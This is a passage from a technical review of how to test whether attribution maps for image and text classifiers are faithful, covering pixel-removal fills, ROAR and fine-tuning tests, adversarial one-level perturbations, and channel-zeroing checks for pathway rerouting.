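Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing pixels and filling them in, once with the original network and once with networks retrained on the filled images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, which rose to 0.94 when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first. Retraining therefore made little difference to the order of the methods with this fill. This is good evidence that retraining, which takes more compute, is often unnecessary, but a bias that affects both versions would not lower the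 correlation.

Imputation can still activate silent channels. In AttributionLab, the average of an orange pixel and a background pixel is about (138, 74, 10), which matches none of the colour detectors, so the silent channels would fire. Trained networks tolerate intermediate colours much better, but a large filled area is unusually smooth and could activate a separate channel. Filling from neighbouring pixels can also restore the evidence that was removed. If the network relies on the blue of a sky, removing half the sky and filling it from the other half changes almost nothing.

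### Generated replacements

A generative model can produce more convincing content than an average of neighbours. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, built such a test for language models that classify text:

1. Train a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label.
2. Mask the 10% of words that the attribution method ranks highest.
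3. Ask the editor to fill them in so that the text fits the classifier's second choice of label.
4. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, mask another 10%, up to half the text.

A method scores well if the editor needs to replace few words. To measure how unfamiliar the edited texts were, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many the classifier assigned a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The figures below are for film reviews, with words chosen by an erasure method.

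| Replacement | Classifier fine-tuned on the task | Off-the-shelf classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Editor based on Pythia-2.8B | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Editor based on GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| Words deleted | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Words replaced by a mask symbol | 0.5% | 93.3% |

The choice of editor matters for the off-the-shelf classifier, while the fine-tuned one treated even mask symbols as ordinary text. A text can be probable overall and still activate an unusual internal channel, so these percentages are no substitute for recording the channels.

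Filling masked regions with generated content also changes what the test measures. An image generator that sees a car with its wheels masked out will probably draw wheels, so a faithful map that highlighted the wheels would appear to have found nothing important. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid this by asking the editor model for text that fits a different label. Their test therefore measures whether new words in those positions can change the answer, not whether the answer depended on the old words. They also warn that the editor may exploit a shortcut in the classifier. With the GPT-J editor and the fine-tuned classifier, changing the answer required replacing 32.2% of the words when the best gradient method chose them and 43.7% with Integrated Gradients, barely below the 44.3% for words chosen at random.

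Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, object to both imputed and generated fills. They argue that most attribution methods measure importance relative to a baseline, so a test that replaces pixels with some other value is biased against those methods. They add that a generator takes away precise control over the edit. They are right that the map's meaning depends on its baseline, but using the same value for the baseline and the fill can make the map and the test agree for the wrong reason, as in the four-pixel example.

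### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed the best-known retraining test in 2019 and called it ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Overwrite a chosen share of each image's highest-ranked pixels, say 30%.
3. Train a new network on the edited training images, with the original labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. Lower is better, because it suggests that the map found the useful pixels.
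5. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods.

The retrained network has seen overwritten pixels throughout its training, so they are no longer out of distribution, but it may rely on different features from the original network. Suppose a bird's beak and its wings each identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. A faithful map ranks the beak highest, so ROAR overwrites it. The new network then learns to use the wings, and accuracy stays high. ROAR gives the correct map a poor score because it measures how much information about the label remains in the images, including information the original network didn't use.

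A previously inactive channel can also become useful. If it responds to black, it now marks where pixels are missing. When the holes trace the bird's outline, the new network can infer the species from their shape. Rong and colleagues identified this leak of information through the mask, which is one reason ROAD uses a less conspicuous fill.

ROAR takes a lot of compute too. Testing nine kinds of map at three removal rates, with five repetitions, requires training 135 new networks for one dataset, as well as computing maps for every training image.

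Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, question whether a better ROAR score means a more informative attribution map. They blurred maps with a simple filter, or replaced each value with the largest one in its 3×3 neighbourhood. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the maximum improved it in 74. The counts for ROAD, which uses imputation, were 78 and 76, so imputation doesn't solve the problem.

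In one example, the input is two random binary pixels and the label always equals the first. The original map marks one of the two pixels as important, depending on the network and the attribution method. A processed version of the map always marks the first pixel, regardless of the network, so it contains no information about the network. It still gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing the first pixel every time removes all information about the label.

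The blurring result alone doesn't prove that ROAR is wrong, because averaging neighbouring values can make a noisy map more accurate even though it adds no information. A second experiment, on photographs of birds, gives stronger evidence against ROAR. It removed pixels at random, either scattered over the image or in a single rectangle, so the choice of pixels didn't depend on the network. The figures are the accuracy after retraining.

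| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for a missing region, so ROAR gives better scores to compact masks. Among the maps that Song and colleagues had not blurred, total variation, a measure of roughness, explained between 82% and 95% of the differences in accuracy. They advise reporting total variation next to the ROAR score, but don't recommend abandoning the test.

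Cai and colleagues defend retraining. Under ROAR with 90% of pixels removed, three gradient methods did worse than random removal on all three of their small datasets, which they blame on negative attributions. ROAR removes the highest values first, so pixels with strongly negative values stay in the image, and these often lie on the object. Suppose two classes start with equal scores, and a feature adds 1 to the correct class and 2 to the other. The feature supports the correct class but lowers its probability from 50% to 27%. The feature's attribution is therefore negative, and the retrained network can still use it.

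Ranking pixels by the absolute size of their attributions solves the part of the problem caused by negative values. Song and colleagues mostly used squared attributions, which are never negative, so the bias they found must have another cause. Cai and colleagues also propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining indicates a better map. The map then doesn't have to find every useful pixel to score well, which helps in the beak and wings example.

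However, it probably doesn't remove the effect of shape. In the bird experiment, scattered pixels still gave 62% accuracy at 90% removal, so a test that rewards high accuracy may favour scattered maps, just as ROAR favours compact ones.

### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

Fine-tuning briefly continues training the existing network, so it takes less computation than retraining and keeps the network closer to the original. Of the versions from Cai and colleagues, KAFT-C needs the least computation. It keeps the highest-ranked pixels and updates only the final layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The earlier layers don't change, so their silent channels respond to black exactly as before. The final layer can learn to ignore these channels, but it can also learn to detect the mask's shape from them.

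Cai and colleagues score a method by the area between two accuracy curves, one from KAFT-C and one from a version that removes the pixels with the largest absolute attributions. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 20.0, compared with 5.2 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and −1.4 for the plain gradient. Cai and colleagues count this order as evidence for their test because theory led them to expect it. That argument is partly circular, and Integrated Gradients also has an advantage because its baseline is the same fill that the test uses. On ImageNet with a Swin transformer, SmoothGrad scored higher than Integrated Gradients, 14.4 to 3.3.

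Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune with random masks that don't depend on any attribution map. One fine-tuned network can therefore serve every method:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on training images with up to a fixed share of their pixels removed at random.
2. Take the pixels that a map ranks highest and remove a random part of them, never more than the share used in step 1.
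3. Repeat with new random choices and record the average fall in accuracy. A large fall is good.
4. Do the same with the lowest-ranked pixels. A small fall is good.

If the test removes at most 10% of the pixels, a 32×32 image loses no more than 102 of its 1,024 pixels. Removing only part of the selected region also makes its outline harder to recognize.

To check their metric, Zheng and colleagues took one attribution map and replaced increasing amounts of it with noise, which gave them six versions in a known order of quality. They then measured how well each test recovered that order when it removed high-ranked pixels. A correlation of −1 means the test recovered the order perfectly, and a positive value means it tended to rank noisier maps higher. Like their metric, the earlier test R-Fidelity removes a random part of the region, but it doesn't use fine-tuning.

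| Dataset and starting map | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four rows without changing the network, so much of the benefit on images seems to come from removing fewer pixels. All four tests also recovered the order perfectly when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead. That is useful for an evaluator who can't fine-tune, but plain removal of the lowest-ranked inputs failed on boiler sensor readings, where its correlation was 0.22 (ideally +1), compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

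ROAR's 0.99 for Grad-CAM is surprising, because noise breaks up a compact map and the bird experiment suggests that ROAR should penalize that. The effect of mask shape evidently varies between datasets, so it needs to be measured for each one. Detecting added noise is also easier than ranking several good attribution methods.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) introduces an in-domain single-deletion score, which fine-tunes the network on masked images and deletes one part of an image at a time. The image never becomes mostly empty, and the mask can't trace an object's outline. But if two parts contain the same evidence, deleting either one alone may change nothing. Among the 23 attribution methods ranked, Integrated Gradients could beat methods based on class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, and networks designed to be explainable did far better than standard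 ones. The sign of the attributions also mattered more than earlier work had assumed.

All these scores describe the fine-tuned network. An evaluator who wants to apply them to the original should at least compare the two networks' probabilities and attribution maps on clean images. If the developer can deploy the fine-tuned network instead, this comparison is unnecessary, as long as the evaluator also computes the maps on that network.

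### Changes of one brightness level

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid large edits altogether. Their test uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change designed to make the network fail:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to every pixel value.
2. Raise or lower each value by one brightness level out of 255, whichever increases the error.
3. Skip the image if its predicted class doesn't change.
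4. Restore the original values, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measure the area under the probability curve. Higher is better.

The edited image looks identical to the original, and the network stays fixed. The random map came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Rankings were also slightly more consistent across datasets and networks than those from Insertion on a blurred image (average correlation 0.47 versus 0.43). SmoothGrad had the best average score (0.562), followed by the plain gradient (0.544) and Grad-CAM++ (0.496). Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map currently available.

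The design of the test gives gradients an advantage, however. For such small changes, the network behaves almost linearly, so restoring pixel $i$ lowers the error $L$ by about

$$\varepsilon\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{255}.$$

The best order for restoring pixels is then close to the order of their absolute gradients, which a gradient map provides. The same approximation explains why the curve rose at 97% of its steps. Nieradzik and colleagues take this as a sign that the image distribution has not shifted. The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, so it can miss evidence that the network would lose only if a whole object disappeared.

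Even a small perturbation can take an input outside the training distribution. It should leave most silent channels in a trained network off, because they respond gradually, but it can separate duplicated channels that always move together in the data. Adversarial perturbations use directions like this, which training never constrained. In the earlier network with two equal inputs and a gradient of (5, −4), lowering the first input by one level and raising the second by one lowers the output by 9. Lowering both by one level, as happens in the data, lowers it by only 1.

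### Adaptive baselines for attribution maps

The attribution method needs a baseline of its own, and every fixed choice hides something. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, confirm the problem with black baselines, which made Integrated Gradients miss a boat's dark hull, and show that a blurred baseline works badly on blurred photographs. Their method, UNI, computes a separate baseline for each image:

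1. Change a copy of the network's weights by one step that makes it worse at recognising this image.
2. Search for a small change to the image that makes the original network's outputs match those of the altered copy.
3. Use the changed image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

On the ResNet-18 classifier, UNI had a Deletion area of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, and an Insertion area of 0.64, compared with 0.26. The class probability also rose much more steadily between the baseline and the image. However, another method had a better (lower) Deletion area on one vision transformer.

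UNI's baseline stays very close to the image. For a 224×224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, the default limit on the total change allows a typical change of about 0.0006 per value, less than a fifth of one brightness level. Silent channels will mostly stay off, which is an advantage over a black baseline. But a person would still see the whole object in UNI's baseline, so it doesn't represent the object's absence. UNI's map shows which tiny changes would reduce the network's confidence, and the method has the same weakness as adversarial perturbations when channels are duplicated.

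Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. Each baseline is therefore in-distribution, but the images between the baseline and the input are blends of two photographs. In the KAFT-C comparison on ImageNet, Expected Gradients scored 15.6 on the Swin transformer and Integrated Gradients scored 3.3, but the two were nearly equal on ResNet50.

### How the settings can decide the winner

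A faithfulness test has many settings besides the fill. Wickstrøm and colleagues considered three step sizes for removing pixels, three fills, and whether to normalise the attributions, which gives 18 combinations that other researchers might accept without question. They then searched for the combination that most favoured each attribution method. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods score best.

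| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The manipulation didn't always work. On ImageNet, Saliency kept the best score in the original settings and in all three manipulated ones.

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but it gives unsuitable settings the same weight as good ones. If two of the three fills activate silent channels, the average mostly reflects those channels. Averaging can also hide a clear pattern. For example, Saliency had the worst average rank on ImageNet despite its four wins. Publishing the rank for each combination is more informative than publishing only the average.

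Metrics can also disagree because they define faithfulness differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency, where a small fall in the output after keeping only the selected features is better, and comprehensiveness, where a large fall after removing them is better.

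Duplicated evidence is enough to make sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree, even when neither result is an error. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to its score if at least one of features A and B is present, and 0.4 if feature C is present. With all three present, the score is 1. Keeping only A lowers the score by 0.4 and keeping only C lowers it by 0.6, so A ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing A changes nothing because B remains, while removing C lowers the score by 0.4, so C ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

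Shanklin and colleagues break each of eight criteria down into the inputs it compares, the response it rewards, and how it combines the results. They argue that the intended use of an explanation should determine these choices. A US bank that refuses a loan, for example, must tell the applicant the principal reasons, so comparing the application with an approved one may make more sense than comparing it with a row of zeros. Their analysis covers tests of a fixed network and leaves out ROAR.

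Sufficiency and comprehensiveness may both be right when they disagree. But if the same criterion gives different winners when removed pixels are blacked out and when they are imputed, the fill is affecting the result. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of fill is part of the question being asked or part of the measurement. In practice, it is part of the question only if the evaluator can explain why that particular value represents absence.

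### A rule for choosing and reporting

If the network can't be changed, the first fill to try is the one that disturbs its channels least on a sample of masked images. This will often be imputation from neighbours, or the true background if the images have one. The test should remove only as many pixels as the recordings support. It should also include a second fill that would fail in a different way, such as blur. Generated content should be used only after checking that it doesn't restore the removed evidence. If the network can be changed, fine-tuning it with random masks is a good alternative. ROAR suits questions about which pixels contain information on the label, and one-level perturbations suit questions about sensitivity.

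Fix the settings before computing any scores, then report:

- the question that the metric answers, the fill, the step size, the range of pixels removed, and any normalisation;
- the full ranking under each fill, along with the baseline that each attribution method used;
- the scores of a random map, a random rectangle, an edge detector, and a blurred copy of each real map;
- the accuracy of any retrained or fine-tuned network on clean images, and how closely its outputs match the original's.

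If the best method changes with the fill, a study should report that no method won. A method that beats the controls under every suitable fill is a reasonable choice, even if the size of its lead varies.

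## Checking whether a high score depends on the channels the model used

Even if an attribution map beats the controls under every fill, its high score may come from pathway rerouting, in which a masked image produces the original prediction through internal features that did not support it on the unmasked image. Suppose a network recognises the bird in a photograph by its beak, but a map ranks some background pixels first. On a grey canvas, those pixels form a texture that the network also associates with the bird. The map then gets a high insertion score, although the texture played no part in the original prediction. The evaluator can't detect this from the output alone and has to examine the channels.

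The main test for rerouting in trained networks is in Zhang and Mcmillan's *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025, since revised). They built a method that maximises only the Insertion score, then examined how its maps reached their scores. (The lead author of AttributionLab is a different Zhang.)

### Optimising the Insertion score directly

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already optimised faithfulness metrics directly for text. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on how a map ranks the words, so finding the best map means searching through rankings. Ten words can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so the search keeps only the most promising partial rankings at each step.

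Zhang and Mcmillan use gradients instead. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), keeps the network fixed and works as follows:

1. Choose five shares $q$ of the image to replace: 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%.
2. For each share, create a soft mask that gives every pixel $p$ a value $\alpha_p$ between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept). The masked image is $\tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)R$, where $R$ is a plain colour drawn at random at every step.
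3. Adjust the mask for 100 steps of gradient descent to minimise
$$-f(\tilde{x}) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_p - (1-q)P\Big|$$
where $f$ is the class score, $P$ is the number of pixels and $\beta$ is 0.1. The second term keeps the retained area close to its target.
4. Start each new mask from the previous one and only add to it, so that the masks are nested.
5. Average the five masks to get the attribution map. A pixel that all five masks keep gets 1, and a pixel that only the largest mask keeps gets 0.2.

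The table shows areas for 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. Insertion starts from a grey canvas here, so the figures aren't comparable with those for RISE's blurred canvas. The last two rows add a constraint called ClipGrad, explained below.

| Method | VGG16: Insertion / Deletion | ResNet50: Insertion / Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.102 | 0.563 / 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.103 | 0.480 / 0.125 |
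| Extremal perturbation | 0.473 / 0.130 | 0.516 / 0.149 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 / 0.039 | 0.154 / 0.065 |
| EQO | 0.729 / 0.185 | 0.849 / 0.207 |
| EQO with ClipGrad (VM) | 0.512 / 0.117 | 0.590 / 0.121 |
| EQO with ClipGrad (IBM) | 0.566 / 0.081 | 0.626 / 0.093 |

EQO has by far the best Insertion area and the worst Deletion area of all 16 methods in the full comparison, so an evaluator who reported both metrics would already have reason to doubt its Insertion result. But the poor Deletion area doesn't prove rerouting, because EQO was not optimized for Deletion.

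### Zeroing the channels behind the original prediction

Zhang and Mcmillan test for rerouting by disabling the channels that supported the original prediction:

1. Run the unmasked image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. In the last block of convolutional layers, zero each channel in turn and find the one whose removal lowers that probability most. Leave it at zero.
3. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
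4. Run the Insertion test twice, once on the intact network and once with the selected channels at zero throughout.
5. Divide the second area by the first to get $\rho$.

For a given image, the set of zeroed channels is the same for every attribution method. A high $\rho$ means that most of the score remains when these channels are zeroed.

In a small example, a photograph has three regions: a beak, wings and a background. Channel A responds to the beak and adds 4 to the bird's score, and channel B responds to the wings and adds 1. Channel C is inactive on the whole photograph, but adds 5 when the background appears on the grey canvas without the beak. The only other class always scores 2. On the whole photograph, the bird therefore scores 5 and has a probability of 0.95. Zeroing B lowers this probability to 0.88 and zeroing A lowers it to 0.27, so the procedure selects A and stops.

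One map restores the beak first, then the wings, then the background. The other restores them in the reverse order.

| Regions restored | Beak first, intact | Beak first, A zeroed | Background first, intact | Background first, A zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
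| Average | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The background-first map wins on Insertion, 0.75 to 0.73. Its $\rho$ is 0.58/0.75, or 0.77, compared with 0.27 for the beak-first map.

On ImageNet, EQO's $\rho$ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. The other methods in the main comparison scored 0.357 to 0.424 on VGG16 and 0.382 to 0.458 on ResNet50. Zeroing the same number of random channels in VGG16 left $\rho$ at about 0.995 for every method, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the drop.

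The stopping threshold largely determines the ordinary values of $\rho$, so a value means little unless the evaluator also reports the threshold. Zeroing the channels cuts the whole photograph's probability to half its original value or less, so a map whose partial images use the same channels as the photograph should have a $\rho$ of around 0.5 or below. When Zhang and Mcmillan stopped at a quarter of the original probability on VGG16, $\rho$ was 0.246 for Grad-CAM and 0.726 for EQO. When they stopped at three quarters, the values were 0.522 and 0.852.

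Multiplying EQO's Insertion areas by $\rho$ gives areas of roughly 0.58 on VGG16 and 0.70 on ResNet50 with the channels zeroed. Both are higher than any other method's area on the intact network, and higher than the damaged network's probability for the complete photograph, which can't exceed 0.5. EQO's partial images therefore can't simply be preserving what was left of the original evidence.

However, a low $\rho$ does not indicate a good map. Integrated Gradients had some of the lowest values, 0.357 and 0.335, but the worst Insertion areas in the comparison.

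### All-black inputs and activation similarity

If EQO can create its own evidence, it should be able to do so on an image that contains none. Zhang and Mcmillan ran it on an all-black image and used it to explain every ImageNet class except the one the network already predicted for that image, which gives 999 trials per network. The method fails a trial if the final masked image makes the class being explained the top prediction.

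EQO induced the requested class in 92.8% of trials on AlexNet, 94.7% on VGG16, 97.1% on ResNet50, 97.9% on GoogLeNet and 100% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are all convolutional networks. It did so in 99.5% of trials on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. The replacement colour in this test is grey, not black, so the optimiser can draw a pattern in shades between the two by choosing how much of each pixel to replace. The test shows that EQO can create evidence for almost any class, but not that it does so on a photograph that contains real evidence.

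Zhang and Mcmillan credit the test to Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, whose paper *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar check on 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, the team asked for an explanation of the class that the network considered least likely. Without a safeguard, their optimiser produced an image of that class every time on all four networks. When they stopped the explanation from activating any unit that the original photograph had not activated, the rate fell to between 0% and 0.2%.

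Another check compares the activations on each partial image with those on the original. Mean squared error measures the size of the difference, and cosine similarity measures whether the same channels are active in the same proportions. In the last block of VGG16, EQO had an error of 3.619 and a similarity of 0.344, compared with 0.731 and 0.561 for RISE. Integrated Gradients had an even lower similarity, 0.260, but an error of only 1.173, so cosine similarity alone would have wrongly singled it out instead of EQO. Its error is probably lower than EQO's because its scattered pixels barely activate the block, while EQO's images activate it more strongly than the original photograph did.

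### Preventing rerouting with ClipGrad

ClipGrad changes how EQO learns its masks. At each convolutional layer, it compares every unit's activation on the masked image, $\tilde{h}$, with its activation on the original image, $h$. A unit here is a single position in a channel's feature map. If $\gamma$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde{h}$, the strictest version, Value Matching (VM), replaces it with

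$$\gamma + |\gamma|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde{h} - h)$$

Gradient descent raises an activation when its gradient is negative. If $\gamma = -3$ and the unit is already above its original value, the formula gives $-3 + 3 = 0$, so the unit no longer pushes the mask towards a higher activation. If the unit is below its original value, the formula gives $-6$ and the push continues. VM therefore blocks every update that would move a unit further from its original activation.

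Inactivated Binary Matching (IBM) is looser because it blocks only updates that would activate a unit that was inactive on the original image. Units that were active can still change. Both rules modify the gradients but not the network's forward computation, so a blocked unit can still become active as a side effect of other updates.

IBM lowers EQO's Insertion area by 0.163 on VGG16 and 0.223 on ResNet50, but the result is still better than that of the best existing method, which scored 0.487 and 0.566. IBM also more than halves the Deletion area, and its $\rho$ is 0.423 and 0.458, within or close to the range of existing methods. VM lowers the Insertion score further but has a lower $\rho$, 0.360 and 0.422. The constraint is still needed with a blurred canvas, since EQO's lead over VM on 500 photographs was 0.260 with a blurred canvas, compared with 0.194 with a grey one.

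On the black canvas, IBM and VM induced the requested class in at most 0.4% of trials. This partly follows from the setup, because the "original" activations are those of a black image and the constraint therefore opposes almost anything that would make the canvas look like another class. But a constraint based on these activations doesn't guarantee a low rate. A third variant, which only stops units from falling below their original values, still induced 95.2% of classes on VGG16. Its $\rho$ was an ordinary 0.424, so computing only $\rho$ would not have revealed the problem.

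The choice of layers to constrain also matters. Applying VM to only the first four layers of VGG16 gave an error of 0.610 in the last block, compared with 0.717 when it was applied to only layers 16 to 30. Early deviations apparently carry forward, so a check on the last block may detect only their effects.

### Interpreting a high rho

A high $\rho$ shows that other channels can carry the score without the zeroed ones. It doesn't show which channels those are, and several kinds could carry the score.

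A high score may depend on silent channels, but it may also depend on ordinary features that happen to be inactive on one image. A channel for feathers, for example, might be inactive on a photograph that shows only a bird's head, yet fire on thousands of training images. ClipGrad doesn't distinguish the two cases, because IBM blocks any unit that is inactive on one image. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found small subsets of pixels that look meaningless to people but that networks classify with at least 99% confidence. To check whether such pixels carry a genuine pattern, it retrains networks on images that keep only those pixels.

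Duplicated channels can also raise $\rho$. The zeroing stops once the probability has halved, so copies of the zeroed channels may remain and supply the same evidence. A mask can also raise the class probability without activating anything new, by hiding evidence for a competing class. For example, if a branch was evidence for "squirrel", covering it raises the probability of "bird".

Zeroing units is also an artificial edit, and it can activate units that were inactive on the original image. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) removed units from VGG16 while trying to preserve its output, and kept the 10% that then seemed most relevant. With a procedure designed to provoke the problem, about 69% of the selected units had been inactive on the original image and became active only because other units were removed.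 With a milder procedure, about 8% were. The researchers call these units dead, but this report describes them only as inactive on that image.

This objection applies more to VGG16 than to ResNet50. VGG16 has layers with ReLUs after the zeroed block, and units there could switch on to compensate. In ResNet50, only an average and a weighted sum follow the block, so zeroing a channel can't activate another. EQO's $\rho$ is slightly higher on ResNet50, which suggests that compensation isn't the main cause. Replacing channels with their average values instead of zero isn't a simple fix, because Zhang and Mcmillan found that it can push $\rho$ above 1.

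The results are also only weak evidence against ordinary attribution methods. EQO optimises only the score, and no other method in the main comparison came near its $\rho$. Extremal perturbation also optimises a mask, but a smooth one, and its $\rho$ values were 0.368 and 0.408. The check is most useful for new methods that learn their maps by maximising something close to the test metric.

This check works less well on transformers. For DeiT-Small, Zhang and Mcmillan masked the image patches that supported the original prediction, rather than zeroing channels. EQO's ratio was 0.453, below the 0.467 and 0.462 of two established methods and not far above VM's 0.397. On the same network, the black-input test gave 99.5% for EQO and 0.1% for VM. One plausible reason the check separates them less well is that masking a patch removes every feature at that location, including any that the masked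 image has newly activated.

### A proposal for combining rho with firing rates

The recordings used to find redundant channels, which give each channel's firing rate and maximum on the training images, could narrow down the explanations. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established test:

1. Run Insertion with the supporting channels zeroed, as for $\rho$, and note the area.
2. Run it again with every other channel capped at its value on the original photograph.
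3. Run it a third time with the caps at the training maxima instead.

| Area with photograph caps | Area with training caps | Likely source of the surviving score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | Remaining support from the photograph, including duplicated channels, or less evidence for other classes |
| Falls | Stays high | Ordinary features that occur in other images |
| Falls | Falls | Silent channels if the responsible channels never fire in training; otherwise, ordinary channels beyond their usual range |

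In the bird example, the area is 0.58 with A zeroed. Capping C at its value on the photograph, which is zero, lowers the area to 0.19. If C never fires on the training images, the training cap also gives 0.19, and C is silent. If C reaches 5 on other photographs, the area stays at 0.58 and C is an ordinary feature. The regression for finding copies would identify any duplicated channels.

The caps would also need to be applied in earlier layers, since a normally silent channel near the input could activate an ordinary one near the output. A cap can also raise the class score if it limits a channel that lowers that score.

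Research on language models, where activations are often edited directly to find out what they represent, offers some evidence on how well this could work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that such edits commonly create unnatural internal states. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but others activate hidden pathways. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains one way an edit can activate a hidden pathway. Suppose one direction in the activations varies between 0 and 1 but has no effect on the output, while another affects the output but is always 0. Copying the component along their diagonal from an input where the first direction is 1 to an input where it is 0 changes both directions from 0 to 0.5 in the second input. The output then changes because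 of a direction that normally never varies.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built the closest existing version of the proposed caps. They gave four language models extra pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts, then searched for edits that would change a pronoun from "he" to "she" or the reverse. When a pathway drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits relied mostly on it. Like EQO, the search used whichever pathway most easily produced the desired result. Limiting later units to the ranges they had on natural prompts with the same answer exposed 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on such a pathway.

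The same training caps exposed at most 2.6% of them when each unit stayed within its own range and only the combination of activations was unnatural. A score that stays high under the caps could therefore still come from a combination that no training image produces.

In models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on out-of-range units. The exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen barred a search from using the most obvious direction. On a grammar task, 49 of the search's 154 successes depended on such units, but those units were also active on natural prompts. So in the one case where rerouting seemed to occur without an added pathway, the likely cause was ordinary units pushed out of range rather than silent ones. It is unknown whether the same holds for EQO on image classifiers.

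## Reading attributions on inputs unlike the training data

In the evaluations so far, the image being explained was ordinary and only its edited copies were unfamiliar to the network. A network in use may also receive whole images unlike its training data, such as an X-ray from a new hospital or a photograph with a logo across it. An attribution map for such an image can correctly identify the pixels that produced the output and still give no information about what the network learned to use during training.

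### What a faithful map shows on an unfamiliar input

Suppose a network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

where $x_1$ is the evidence from an object and $x_2$ is the brightness of one corner. No training image had a corner brighter than 1, so the ReLU is a silent channel with an untrained weight of 3. A new image has a bright label in the corner, with $x = (1, 2)$, and the output is 4. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1 to the object and 3 to the corner, and so does occlusion.

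This map is faithful, since dimming the corner to an ordinary 0.5 lowers the output to 1, which shows that the label supplied the other 3. But the weight could equally have been 0 or −3, and the map would have given the corner 0 or −3. The same problem affects gradients in directions that the training data do not constrain.

A reader who takes the attribution map as evidence of what the model learned will search the training set for bright labels and find none. The reader may then decide that the map is wrong, ignore it and trust the output. That would be a serious mistake, because the label produced three quarters of the output and nothing in training makes that part reliable.

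One way to avoid the confusion is to refuse to explain such inputs. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) defines attribution only for inputs drawn from the data distribution, and rules out any method that uses OOD inputs to build the explanation. This makes sense for someone studying how a network works on the data it is meant for, but it doesn't help a doctor who already has an output of 4 and wants to know where it came from. For the doctor's purpose, a faithful attribution on an OOD input has to match what influences the output on that input, and any claim about what the network learned needs separate evidence.

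### Watermarks that the network did or did not learn to use

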